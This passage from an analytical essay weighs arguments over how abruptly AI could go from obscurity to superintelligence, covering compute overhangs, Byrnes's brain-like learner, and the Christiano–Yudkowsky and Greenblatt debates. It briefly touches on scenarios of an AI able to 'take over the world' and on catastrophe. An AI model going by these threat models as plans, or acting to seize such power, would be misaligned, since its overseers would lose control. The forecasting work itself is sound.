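Byrnes replied that a brain stores far fewer bits of information than it has synapses. He estimated that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the sort of knowledge an LLM has, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives roughly 10 gigabytes, which a single gaming GPU could read 100 times a second. Cannell answered that using knowledge stored so compactly would require much more computation.

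Byrnes disputed this using GPT-3 as an example. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP on a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, which is ten times as much. But this comparison treats a token as equal to a thought, so it is too rough to settle much.

In 2024, Byrnes made two corrections that move him closer to Cannell's position. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also accepted that a learner needs far more storage capacity than it ends up using, perhaps because it must track many unlikely guesses until the evidence rules them out. The smaller figure may therefore be too low for a model in training, even if it is right for a finished one. Byrnes still thought, with some doubts, that a single gaming GPU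 would probably be enough to run a human-level AI.

A learner spread over hundreds of chips also depends on the links between them, because the chips must exchange results at every step and these links carry less data than a chip's connection to its own memory. If the learner takes in experience in strict order, adding chips shortens its training only up to a point. Suppose each step covers a tenth of a second of experience and takes the chips a millisecond to complete. A billion seconds of experience is 10 billion steps, which would take about four months even on all of Colossus 2. Chips the learner didn't need could train other learners during that time.

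## The case that the gains would be abrupt

Clusters that can supply thousands of human lifetimes of computation will produce a sharp takeoff only if a new algorithm can quickly use that surplus to become more capable. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Oxford, argued in 2010 that this would happen if software was the last requirement to be met. Steven Byrnes has since argued, more radically, that even the surplus hardware hardly matters.

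### Hardware first, software last

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a prediction by several AI researchers that hardware would cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, that software for human-level AI would follow within two decades of that, and that such AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. The step from hardware to software is weak, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing what program to run on it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Progress may instead depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be run one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably could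 not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use most of the computing power its developers have. Little will be left for further copies, and growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving for years after it becomes powerful enough to run a human-level AI. Whoever finds the program can then immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version. Shulman and Sandberg expected these AIs to work on AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. They concluded that human-level AI should bring gentler change if it arrives early than if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that it would arrive both late and smoothly.

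A formula shows how the surplus depends on the delay, counted from the moment when the largest computer could just run one human-level AI:

copies at arrival = 2^(delay / doubling time of hardware)

If computing capacity doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, a five-year delay leaves enough to run about 6 copies. If it doubles every seven months, as it does in the largest AI data centres, the same delay leaves enough for about 380.

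The gentle half of the corollary now looks weaker, because it assumes that running an AI is the computationally demanding part, which is not true of LLMs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as one copy uses in a year of work. A company that used all its chips for a year to train such a model could then run several hundred million copies on them. For people, Byrnes puts the ratio at about 20, since a 20-year-old engineer's brain has already done about 20 times as much computation as it will do in the next year of work. The corollary therefore fits a brain-efficient learner better than it fits LLMs. Chips that were just sufficient to train such a learner in a year could run only about 20 copies of it, so running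 many more would require clusters that were already larger than training needed.

Shulman and Sandberg also imagined a breakthrough after a long period of disappointing results, but LLMs have been useful enough to pay for the data centres that a new algorithm would inherit. If a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain were found now, it would have a large surplus of computing power to use, but other capable AI would already be at work.

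Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that human-level AI should arrive early, when the computing overhang would be smaller. Byrnes answers that if human-level AI can run on a gaming computer, the chance to avoid an overhang passed long ago.

### Byrnes's argument and its support

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of AI, modelled on the human brain's learning algorithm, to go from obscurity to superintelligence in at most two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Some of the claims in his argument are much better supported than others.

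| Claim | Support Byrnes gives |
|---|---|
| A general learning algorithm exists, and it is simple enough for people to discover | Argued from the human brain |
| LLMs lack it and will never reach superintelligence | Stated as a belief, without an argument |
| One gaming GPU could run a human-level AI | Argued in his 2023 post, with 75% confidence |
| One gaming GPU, or something like it, could also train one | Labelled "my guess" |
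| 0 to 30 person-years of research separate "seemingly irrelevant" from superintelligence | Several arguments, but the number is a guess |
| The passage takes 0 to 2 years, and possibly a single training run | Inferred from the claims above and a guess about training time |

The sudden-discovery scenario assumes the first claim and does not need the second. How quickly events follow the discovery depends on the other four.

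### The brain as proof

Byrnes argues from the human cortex that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and in his view it runs more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The same tissue learns to see, speak, move and reason. Readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform can apply the argument to the whole brain, because its design has to fit into a small genome and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With this one design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

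The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, but is much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. Even one per cent of the genome, written out as computer code, would fill some 200,000 lines. Byrnes himself reports that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that simulations based on these theories are still toys. He infers that an important insight is missing, since programmers could turn a correct and complete theory into a machine that does everything the cortex does. But we would expect the same failure if the cortex were just complicated.

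Critics ask why nobody has found the algorithm if it is simple and worth so much money. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and adds that a proof can look elegant afterwards and still take enormous work to find. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but the suitcase is a weak comparison because thousands of well-paid researchers were never working on it, as they are on machine learning.

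Byrnes's argument also relies on the brain being a single design that can learn any job. There are 8 billion people with basically the same brain design, and one who wants to take up industrial design simply learns it. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to adapt AI to each industry, whereas many economists expect people to spend years doing so and many LLM researchers expect AI to do it itself. If a brain-efficient learner worked the same way as people, reaching human level in general would make it useful in every field after a period of study, which would remove one of the usual reasons to expect slow change.

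### Training on a gaming GPU

Most of the support for Byrnes's figures on computation comes from the 2023 post, which deals mainly with running an AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU then on sale, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to his upper bound of 10^14. His 75% confidence applies to about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. He uses the ratio of 20 to extend the estimate from running an AI to training one, so if one GPU can do an adult's thinking, hardware of the same order can also do the learning.

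An AI that learned at human speed would take as long as a childhood to train. If the brain computes at the speed Byrnes estimates, an RTX 4090 would need 38 years to do a lifetime's computation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects training to be much faster, with researchers using at least ten H100s and finishing a full run in perhaps a couple of weeks. A single gaming GPU might take many months. He also says the new kind of AI will need a thousand times less training computation than the LLMs of 2022. These estimates imply different totals for training computation.

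| Basis | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Central lifetime anchor | 10^24 |
| A billion seconds at Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^23 |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training (2 × 10^25) | 2 × 10^22 |
| Ten H100s at full speed for two weeks | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| One RTX 4090 at full speed for a year | 2.6 × 10^21 |

The lowest figure is about 40 times below Byrnes's estimate of the brain's own lifetime computation, so a learner that used so little would have to be more efficient than the brain. Byrnes can consistently think that it would be, because his 10^14 FLOP/s is an upper bound, but the further reduction in computation is part of the guess.

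The two-week training time is also optimistic. Byrnes assumes training would be more than 100 times faster than human learning, because it would take faster steps, learn many things in parallel, and avoid human inefficiencies. A 100-fold speed-up would shorten a billion seconds of learning to about four months, and finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of roughly 800-fold. If each run took four months, a team could complete only six in succession in two years. That is still quick, but it leaves less room for mistakes than two-week runs would.

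The jump could be abrupt even if training took far more compute than Byrnes estimates. If a run took 10^26 FLOP, about 10,000 times what the ten H100s could perform in two weeks, Colossus 2 could still complete one every three days. The compute required mainly determines who could do the training. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence if his figures are right, but at 10^26 FLOP only the owners and large customers of big clusters could.

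In 2023 Byrnes listed ways he might be wrong by three orders of magnitude or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss a principle of the brain that saves a great deal of computation, and would make up for it with more chips. The first human-level systems would then run on large clusters, with the efficient version still to come. In 2025 he expected developers to find most of the easy savings early, while the algorithm still looked irrelevant, because nobody would run a year-long training if a few months of programming could make it much shorter. This is a sensible reason to expect faster code, but it is less convincing for a missing principle, which programmers cannot add by optimising what they already have.

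### From irrelevance to superintelligence

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years counts only the work done after the new kind of AI becomes clearly relevant, for example because people use it widely for intellectual work or because many believe it will soon lead to human-level AI. He agrees that reaching this point will be hard. LLMs have made it harder, since a rival will attract little attention or money until it can do things that LLMs cannot. He compares the new algorithm's likely status shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, a field that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most people ignore.

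The starting point therefore depends partly on how good LLMs are. The better they become, the longer a rival algorithm will seem irrelevant, and the less it will have left to learn when people notice it. This would account for part of the abruptness in Byrnes's account. A laboratory that had worked on the algorithm for ten years might see steady progress where outsiders saw a sudden leap.

Byrnes also expects the final stretch to be short because a brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself. LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them many abilities but, in his view, makes it unclear how they could go far beyond existing human knowledge. His example is children who grow up without hearing grammatical language and create one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM trained on data without grammatical language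 would not invent any. He expects any obstacle that could keep a brain-like learner from superintelligence to also keep it from useful intellectual work. Once it had overcome those obstacles, it would pass through the human level much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games, did in Go.

At that point developers could improve the system in ways that evolution could not easily improve a person. They could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes thinks these steps need little research. Most of them use computing power, so a surplus of chips would be most useful here.

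He also expects the transition to happen largely inside a laboratory. Cheap training would free developers from having to earn money early to pay for chips, and their engineers would gain more by improving the model than by preparing the current version for customers. Some developers might also hold it back over safety concerns. Superintelligence could then arrive before the public had used any earlier version. If training were expensive, the first reason would be much weaker, since investors who had paid for a large cluster would want revenue.

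### The demand for a bottleneck

Byrnes tries hardest to answer an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. Christiano argues that developers can use more chips, higher speed or many copies before AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever their systems lack. By the time AI matches people, he argues, developers will already have used up most of the easy gains, and further progress will be slow.

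Byrnes replies that slow progress needs a cause. Developers will add any ingredient that is easy to add, so anyone who predicts a gradual takeoff has to name a problem that takes a long time to fix. With that problem unsolved, the new kind of AI must be able to do impressive things that are clearly on the way to human-level intelligence, but still fall short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes cannot think of any such problem. He allows in a footnote that it could be ten thousand small things, but he considers this unlikely if intelligence has a simple core.

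Asking people who expect smooth gains to name the part of the algorithm that would be slow to improve is useful because it makes their expectation specific enough to examine. It is weaker as an argument for a sharp takeoff, because nobody knows the algorithm and so nobody could be expected to name that part.

Limited computing power could slow the gains, and Byrnes can dismiss this possibility only because he expects training to take little computation. If a run takes 10^22 FLOP, Colossus 2 could complete about 300,000 runs in 90 days, and researchers could try almost any idea at full scale. If a run takes 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's median, it could complete three. Researchers would then have to choose their experiments carefully and wait weeks for each result, and a system could be impressive for years while they worked on it. Byrnes's estimate that little research would be needed therefore depends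 heavily on his guess about computation. In a comment on the post, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, names a related possible bottleneck, the time it would take to make an inefficient early version as efficient as the brain.

Byrnes argues that a "neuroscience overhang" would help researchers get past any remaining obstacle. They have published some 100,000 detailed papers on the brain, but without an overall theory they cannot tell which details matter. Once they understand in broad outline how the brain works things out, he claims, they will quickly see what each detail is for and copy whatever their program lacks. An overall theory often makes scattered observations easier to interpret. But a paper on a type of neuron describes cells and chemicals, and someone would still have to work out which computation they perform and whether a chip needs it. Byrnes gives no example of a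 field that turned its old literature into working technology this quickly.

In July 2026 he added a reply to people who cite the history of LLMs as a long series of improvements that raised efficiency by many orders of magnitude. He thinks this account is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes the gains to LLMs' reliance on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like learner would not need.

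### Why the argument does not need self-improving AI

Shulman and Sandberg needed an intelligence explosion to get from many copies to a sharp takeoff. Byrnes does not, and he explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard each further improvement is. Some people who expect LLMs to reach superintelligence also predict a sharp takeoff. They think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right kind of algorithm, so ordinary human effort will be enough for a sharp takeoff.

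He contrasts his figure of 30 person-years with AI-2027, a scenario in which LLMs automate AI research and which he reads as needing millions of person-years to make the same progress. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in a year if they could divide it among themselves. Ten thousand people would need a century to do one million person-years, which is why that scenario depends on an enormous workforce of automated researchers.

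Byrnes agrees that AI could eventually do excellent AI research, but he expects this to shorten the transition only slightly. He argues that an AI that good at research would owe its skill to a general competence that also applied to every other field, so the decisive step would already have happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, put much more weight on AI improving itself than Byrnes does.

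### Yudkowsky and old home computers

Yudkowsky has made the most extreme claims about how little hardware intelligence needs. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thought at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though he was unsure about fine motor control. He also said he would not be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995. At one operation per clock cycle, a 12.5-megahertz 286 would perform 80 million times fewer operations per second than the central estimate for the brain.

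Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim, and he mentions two objections to the one about the 286. The first is that the chip is too slow to process video in real time. Greyscale video of 320 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second leaves it about five clock cycles per pixel, less than one multiplication takes. A clever program could avoid much of this work by checking a fraction of the pixels and then following only the part that matters, as the human eye does. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes suspects that this cannot hold enough knowledge for a human range of tasks. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, which is about 600 times as much.

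Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, quotes two of Yudkowsky's general reasons to think that the brain is inefficient. One is that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. The other is that chips can perform a billion sequential steps per second while neurons manage about a hundred, and some tasks are far more efficient to do in sequence. Cannell answers that getting close to the thermodynamic minimum would require exotic reversible computers with severe drawbacks. He adds that a chip that performed one operation at a time would waste almost all of its transistors, which is why AI runs on highly parallel GPUs. The energy argument also concerns only the energy used per operation, so it does not show that intelligence needs fewer operations.

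In a late 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, Yudkowsky explained why he does not give a more specific argument. He said he had ideas about how to build human-level AI that made him distrust any estimate based on the brain's computation. But he thought that explaining a correct theory would help people build something dangerous, and that an argument from an incorrect theory would be unsound. Ngo replied that learning more specifics had sometimes moved him in the opposite direction. He had once been persuaded that AI would shoot ahead as humans had shot ahead of other apes, until he looked into the causes and concluded that a sudden shift in culture, which AI training would not repeat, was partly responsible. Yudkowsky's caution may be reasonable, but it leaves other people with no argument to check, and his word alone is weak evidence for a claim this far from other estimates.

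Even if the claims were true, they would be little evidence of how abrupt a takeoff would be. Yudkowsky thought people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to human-level AI on a 1995 computer. He was describing the limit of what ingenuity could eventually achieve, and if that limit takes centuries to approach, progress toward it could be slow.

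## The case that efficiency would arrive gradually

A program usually needs far more hardware when it first works than after engineers have perfected it. Paul Christiano built a general case for gradual takeoff on this pattern, and Ryan Greenblatt applied it in 2025 to the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. In their view, surplus chips would let developers use poor versions of the algorithm well before they had a good one, using up the overhang in stages.

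### A worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will usually build a worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to build. He also argued that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would change the world almost as much as the real thing. If both are true, the world will already be changing fast when the most capable systems arrive. Christiano thought this reasoning had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

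Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly five times the usual rate, so even this gradual takeoff would be a drastic change. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

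Part of the argument is economic. Christiano reasoned that if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half that sum, trained a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits for six months. Investors who knew about this opportunity would almost certainly take it.

In a written debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested measuring AI progress by tracking computation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said people can do almost any task first with a great deal of computation, and later with less as the technology improves. He expects earlier systems to have done practically the same things as the decisive system. If one prototype could improve itself far beyond human ability in a day, then years before, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have been the decisive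 system.

The larger the available clusters, the less efficient an algorithm needs to be to reach human level on them. A compute overhang therefore makes the first human-level version arrive earlier, while the algorithm is still inefficient, and that version uses much of the surplus compute. For a jump to use thousands of human lifetimes of spare computation, the algorithm would have to go from useless to nearly as efficient as the brain before anyone ran a mediocre version on a large cluster.

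### Precursors that do nothing

Yudkowsky agrees that every breakthrough has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, the same pile almost sustained one and had no practical use. Each atom that splits in a pile causes k others to split on average. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with k = 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while one with k = 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI will cross a similar threshold, so a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before a great one.

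Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers will push for usefulness from the beginning. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison still shows that a small change to a design can unlock many abilities at once, whatever was being selected for. He is right that such a design exists, but a single case from evolution is weak evidence about whether engineers looking for useful intermediate designs would find any.

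Yudkowsky also gave an example more relevant to a sudden discovery, in which an AI system starts working only when someone tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but said it does not happen to the best systems in a field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements.

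A system that learns as efficiently as the human brain might well begin as an individual project. Yudkowsky argued that inventors often build unprecedented prototypes at the edge of a big field, where there is little investment. The Wright brothers, for example, spent a tiny fraction of what the world was spending on transportation. Christiano accepted that a newcomer whose approach is improving faster can be hugely successful, depending on whether it enters the competition when it is far ahead of the established systems or still slightly worse. He bets that it will enter when it is still slightly worse.

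Christiano named circumstances that would move his view towards Yudkowsky's. One is that people cannot or will not use AI to speed up AI research, and then suddenly start. Another is that total spending on research and development, after reaching $100 billion over the whole history of the field, rises to $1 trillion in a single year. An algorithm that nobody had funded, taken up by companies that already control hundreds of thousands of chips, would come close to the second case. Christiano's argument therefore makes a sharp takeoff unlikely in this scenario only if people notice the algorithm early and use it while it is still bad.

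Large jumps in technological progress are very rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument that raises the chance of one for AGI above this base rate, although it treats the question as open. The low base rate is a reason to doubt that anyone will suddenly find a learner as sample-efficient as a human, but it is less useful for working out what would happen if someone did.

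### An inefficient learner on a large cluster

Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes, like Christiano's essay, starts from the premise that researchers will have a weaker version of the algorithm before they work out the most efficient way to do what the brain does. Greenblatt suggests that this version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime of computation to match top human experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. It would run first on the largest clusters. Developers might also combine it with LLMs, in which case its gains would partly merge into existing trends.

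He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He thinks the takeoff would be slowed by the work of improving an algorithm that is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain until it equals the brain. This is the bottleneck he offers in response to Byrnes, who asks anyone expecting gradual change to name one.

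Greenblatt doubts that a simple core of intelligence would make that work quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern LLMs work, yet researchers needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. He also thinks the brain is much more complicated than an LLM, even counting only the parts that matter for learning. He considers Byrnes's neuroscience overhang, in which 100,000 old papers would let researchers work everything out at once, possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate the research.

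He concedes that an inefficient learner could be held up by how fast its developers can add chips, or by how fast the world can make them. Developers could add chips quickly if the data centres built for LLMs were still standing. This hardware overhang would therefore shorten the wait for the first human-level version, even if it did not produce a jump afterwards.

### How long a thousandfold gap would last

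A thousand lifetimes of computation is

1,000 × 10^24 = 10^27 FLOP,

about twice what Grok 4 took to train. All of Colossus 2 could perform it in about 30 days, so the first version would already be within reach of the largest companies. The surplus left over when it arrived would depend on how wasteful it was:

surplus = lifetimes the cluster can perform / lifetimes the learner needs

In 90 days, Colossus 2 can perform about 3,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. That would be enough to train about 3,000 learners as efficient as the brain, but only about 3 that each needed 1,000 lifetimes of computation.

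How quickly the rest of the surplus opened up would depend on the rate at which researchers improved the algorithm:

years to close the gap = log(1,000) / log(improvement per year)

The table applies this to three rates. The chips are of the kind in Colossus 2, running at 35% of their peak speed.

| Training computation, in lifetimes | Chips for a 90-day run | Years after the first version, at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
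|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 150 | 6.3 | 3 | 1.7 |

These rates only illustrate how much the answer depends on them, since nobody can forecast progress on an algorithm that does not exist. Threefold a year is roughly Alexander's figure for recent progress in AI algorithms. A young field with many easy improvements left might move faster, and early versions of the algorithm would be doing AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar feedback, in which AI speeds up research a little at first and ends up doing the vast majority of it. Progress could then be continuous and still very fast.

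The clusters would grow while efficiency improved. If the largest one kept doubling in computing power every seven months, it would be about 35 times more powerful after three years. If the algorithm also improved tenfold a year, the number of lifetimes the cluster could train in 90 days would rise from 3 to about 100,000 in that time. Owners would end up with a larger surplus than a sudden discovery would give them today, but they, their competitors and governments would have seen it build up.

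Greenblatt's estimate of "more than a year" seems conservative compared with these figures. To train on a single RTX 4090 within a year, a learner would have to be about 385,000 times more efficient than the first version. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, researchers would need just over three years to reach that level.

The result depends on the figure of 1,000 lifetimes, which Greenblatt offers as an example without deriving it. If the first version to match human experts needed only 10 lifetimes, Colossus 2 could train 300 such models in 90 days from the outset, and most of the overhang would remain. Byrnes expects something like this, because he thinks developers will improve their code early rather than wait for a year-long training run. That incentive is weaker for a company that could finish the wasteful run in a month. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $740 million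 even for a company that owned its chips, and few companies would spend that on an unproven idea. A developer would presumably try 10^24 FLOP first, then 10^25 and 10^26. If the results improved steadily, other people in the company would notice the new approach's progress well before the largest run.

### Copying something that evolution built in steps

Another commenter on Byrnes's post gave a biological reason to expect useful early versions. Evolution keeps small changes that help an animal and discards the others. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many innovations that were useful when they appeared, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in about one step. A researcher who had discovered only some of these innovations should already have something that works. The commenter added that one innovation could still account for most of the total value, even if every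 step before it helped a little.

A second commenter disputed the inference. Engineers developed the modern steam engine gradually from cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. People who reverse-engineer the brain might be in the same position, since they would be copying a finished design in whatever order they came to understand its parts.

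The steam engine shows that people can copy something without following the path by which it developed, but not that copying is usually all or nothing. An engineer who is missing a valve can often use a cruder one, and AI researchers have many methods they could substitute for a missing part of the brain. The analogy applies best if the missing piece is the learning rule on which everything else depends, which is what Byrnes believes about the cortex.

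The second commenter also suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. On the way from rats to humans, evolution had to find genes that supplied a bigger brain with oxygen and protected it from cancer. A researcher who had built a rat-like learner could scale it up by changing one number and buying more GPUs. If this is right, the intermediate stages took evolution a long time for reasons that do not apply to computers, and the step from rat-like to human-like learning could be short.

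Byrnes agrees that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the early versions would stay obscure because they would be too weak to impress anyone used to LLMs. The first commenter replied that this implies a lot of work to make the system impressive and very little to get from there to superintelligence, and asked why both stages wouldn't take a lot of work. Byrnes's explanation relies on the claim in dispute, that intelligence has a simple core.

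### Mixing in human data

LLMs became useful early because they learn from human text, and Greenblatt expects developers to train a brain-like learner the same way. He thinks the brain's algorithm, suitably modified, would probably perform better after 10^26 FLOP of imitation on the best data, though the brain itself does not imitate on anything like that scale. Companies would want the earlier returns, and the new approach would start making money while its own learning was still inefficient.

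Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way of learning. If an LLM sees someone say something in a certain context during training, it will tend to say the same thing in that context. When a smart person, Alice, hears something she does not understand, she says "Huh?" and tries to work it out. Byrnes expects that she would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat the remark. He accepts that being able to predict what others would say helps her, but he regards this as a different process from copying. He expects a system that still uses imitation to be no better than an LLM. That would leave his claim intact, because the claim covers only the gap between doing things LLMs cannot do and superintelligence.

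Greenblatt answered that LLMs learn more from their data than how to repeat it. Training on miscellaneous programs makes them better in all kinds of other contexts, and he thinks people learn from others in a similar, largely unconscious way, though their memory is much worse. Whether Byrnes calls this imitation or prediction, Greenblatt thinks data from people can help a system move more smoothly through the human range of ability. He also thinks it does not matter whether the brain's algorithm can use such data without modification, because developers only need to find some way to use it.

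DeepMind's Go programs provide partial evidence. The first AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, came later and beat it. As Byrnes would expect, the human data did not determine the final level of play. But it did lead to a world-class program sooner, which supports Greenblatt's view of which version people use first.

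The two also disagree about adding parts of the brain's design to LLMs. Byrnes thinks the cortex holds the essential ingredient. He thinks the other components, such as feedback loops and learning from rewards, are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to LLM researchers, who use them wherever they help. This is a fair reason to doubt that neuroscience will supply many small upgrades, but a half-understood cortex algorithm might still improve LLMs before it can do anything impressive alone.

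Go also came up as a model of the whole transition. In response to Byrnes's comparison of a brain-like learner to AlphaZero, Greenblatt pointed out that Go and chess programs as a group took many years to pass through the human range. He used a training chart for AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much playing strength increased with computation, measured in standard deviations, a unit for how spread out a group's abilities are. Between the 15th and the 40th hour of training, the program went from about the 1,000th best player in the world to somewhat better than the best, a gain of roughly 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computation. He thinks this overstates the usual gain, and puts the true figure at 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation.

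On that basis, he estimates that going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI systems in general, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to improve performance by only about 1.2 standard deviations at the point where they match top experts. If a brain-like learner were already using a third of the largest cluster at that point, using the rest would improve it by little more than half a standard deviation.

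Byrnes offered a different analogy with Go, which he called imperfect. LLMs correspond to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, and the new approach corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this implies a gentler transition than Byrnes describes. LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new approach would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

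### Which disputes are factual

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Greenblatt calls the takeoff he expects slower, but he means roughly six months to a few years, depending on the starting point, with some chance of about a decade. Byrnes's range is zero to two years, starting when the new approach still seems irrelevant, so the two ranges overlap. Whether learning from what people say counts as imitation or prediction is also partly a matter of wording, although it is a factual question whether training on human text would help or hinder a brain-like learner.

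Other disputes are factual but hard to settle in advance. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding bets about the near future because Yudkowsky's view allows ordinary progress to continue until shortly before a catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted this, but he could win such a bet only after the catastrophe had happened.

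EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, did little to settle the debate. In a later conversation in the series that Ngo and Yudkowsky had begun, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the time. He also admitted that he was having trouble working out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, and nobody can say how large the jump was without that number. Even a large jump would not show a gain in compute efficiency, because simulated frames replaced some of the real ones.

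Three quantities would help most in deciding between the two sides. The first is how fast learning algorithms usually improve, which researchers can measure now. The second is how much a system gains from each tenfold increase in computation near the top of the human range, which they can partly measure in games. The third is how much computation the first brain-like system would need to do something LLMs cannot, which nobody will know until such a system exists. If it needs about 10^27 FLOP, its developers will have used most of today's largest cluster to reach that point. If it needs about 10^24, they will have thousands of times more computation than they need.

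## Whether learning algorithms improve in large steps or small ones

The estimate that a wasteful brain-like learner would take about two to six years to match the brain uses rates of improvement from studies of LLMs. Those studies treat progress as a smooth curve. If LLMs improved through a few large steps with little progress in between, these rates are a poor guide to progress after a discovery.

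### The Transformer and everything else

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions were responsible. They ran ablations on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all LLMs. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older equivalent and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

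Most components saved less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. The team also compared the modern design with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading type of language model before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The team then included published estimates of the gains from better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" designs that use only some of their parameters for each token. These raise the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000.

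Much of the rest came to light when the team trained networks of many sizes. For each type of network, the loss above the unavoidable minimum followed a simple law:

excess loss = A × C^(−α)

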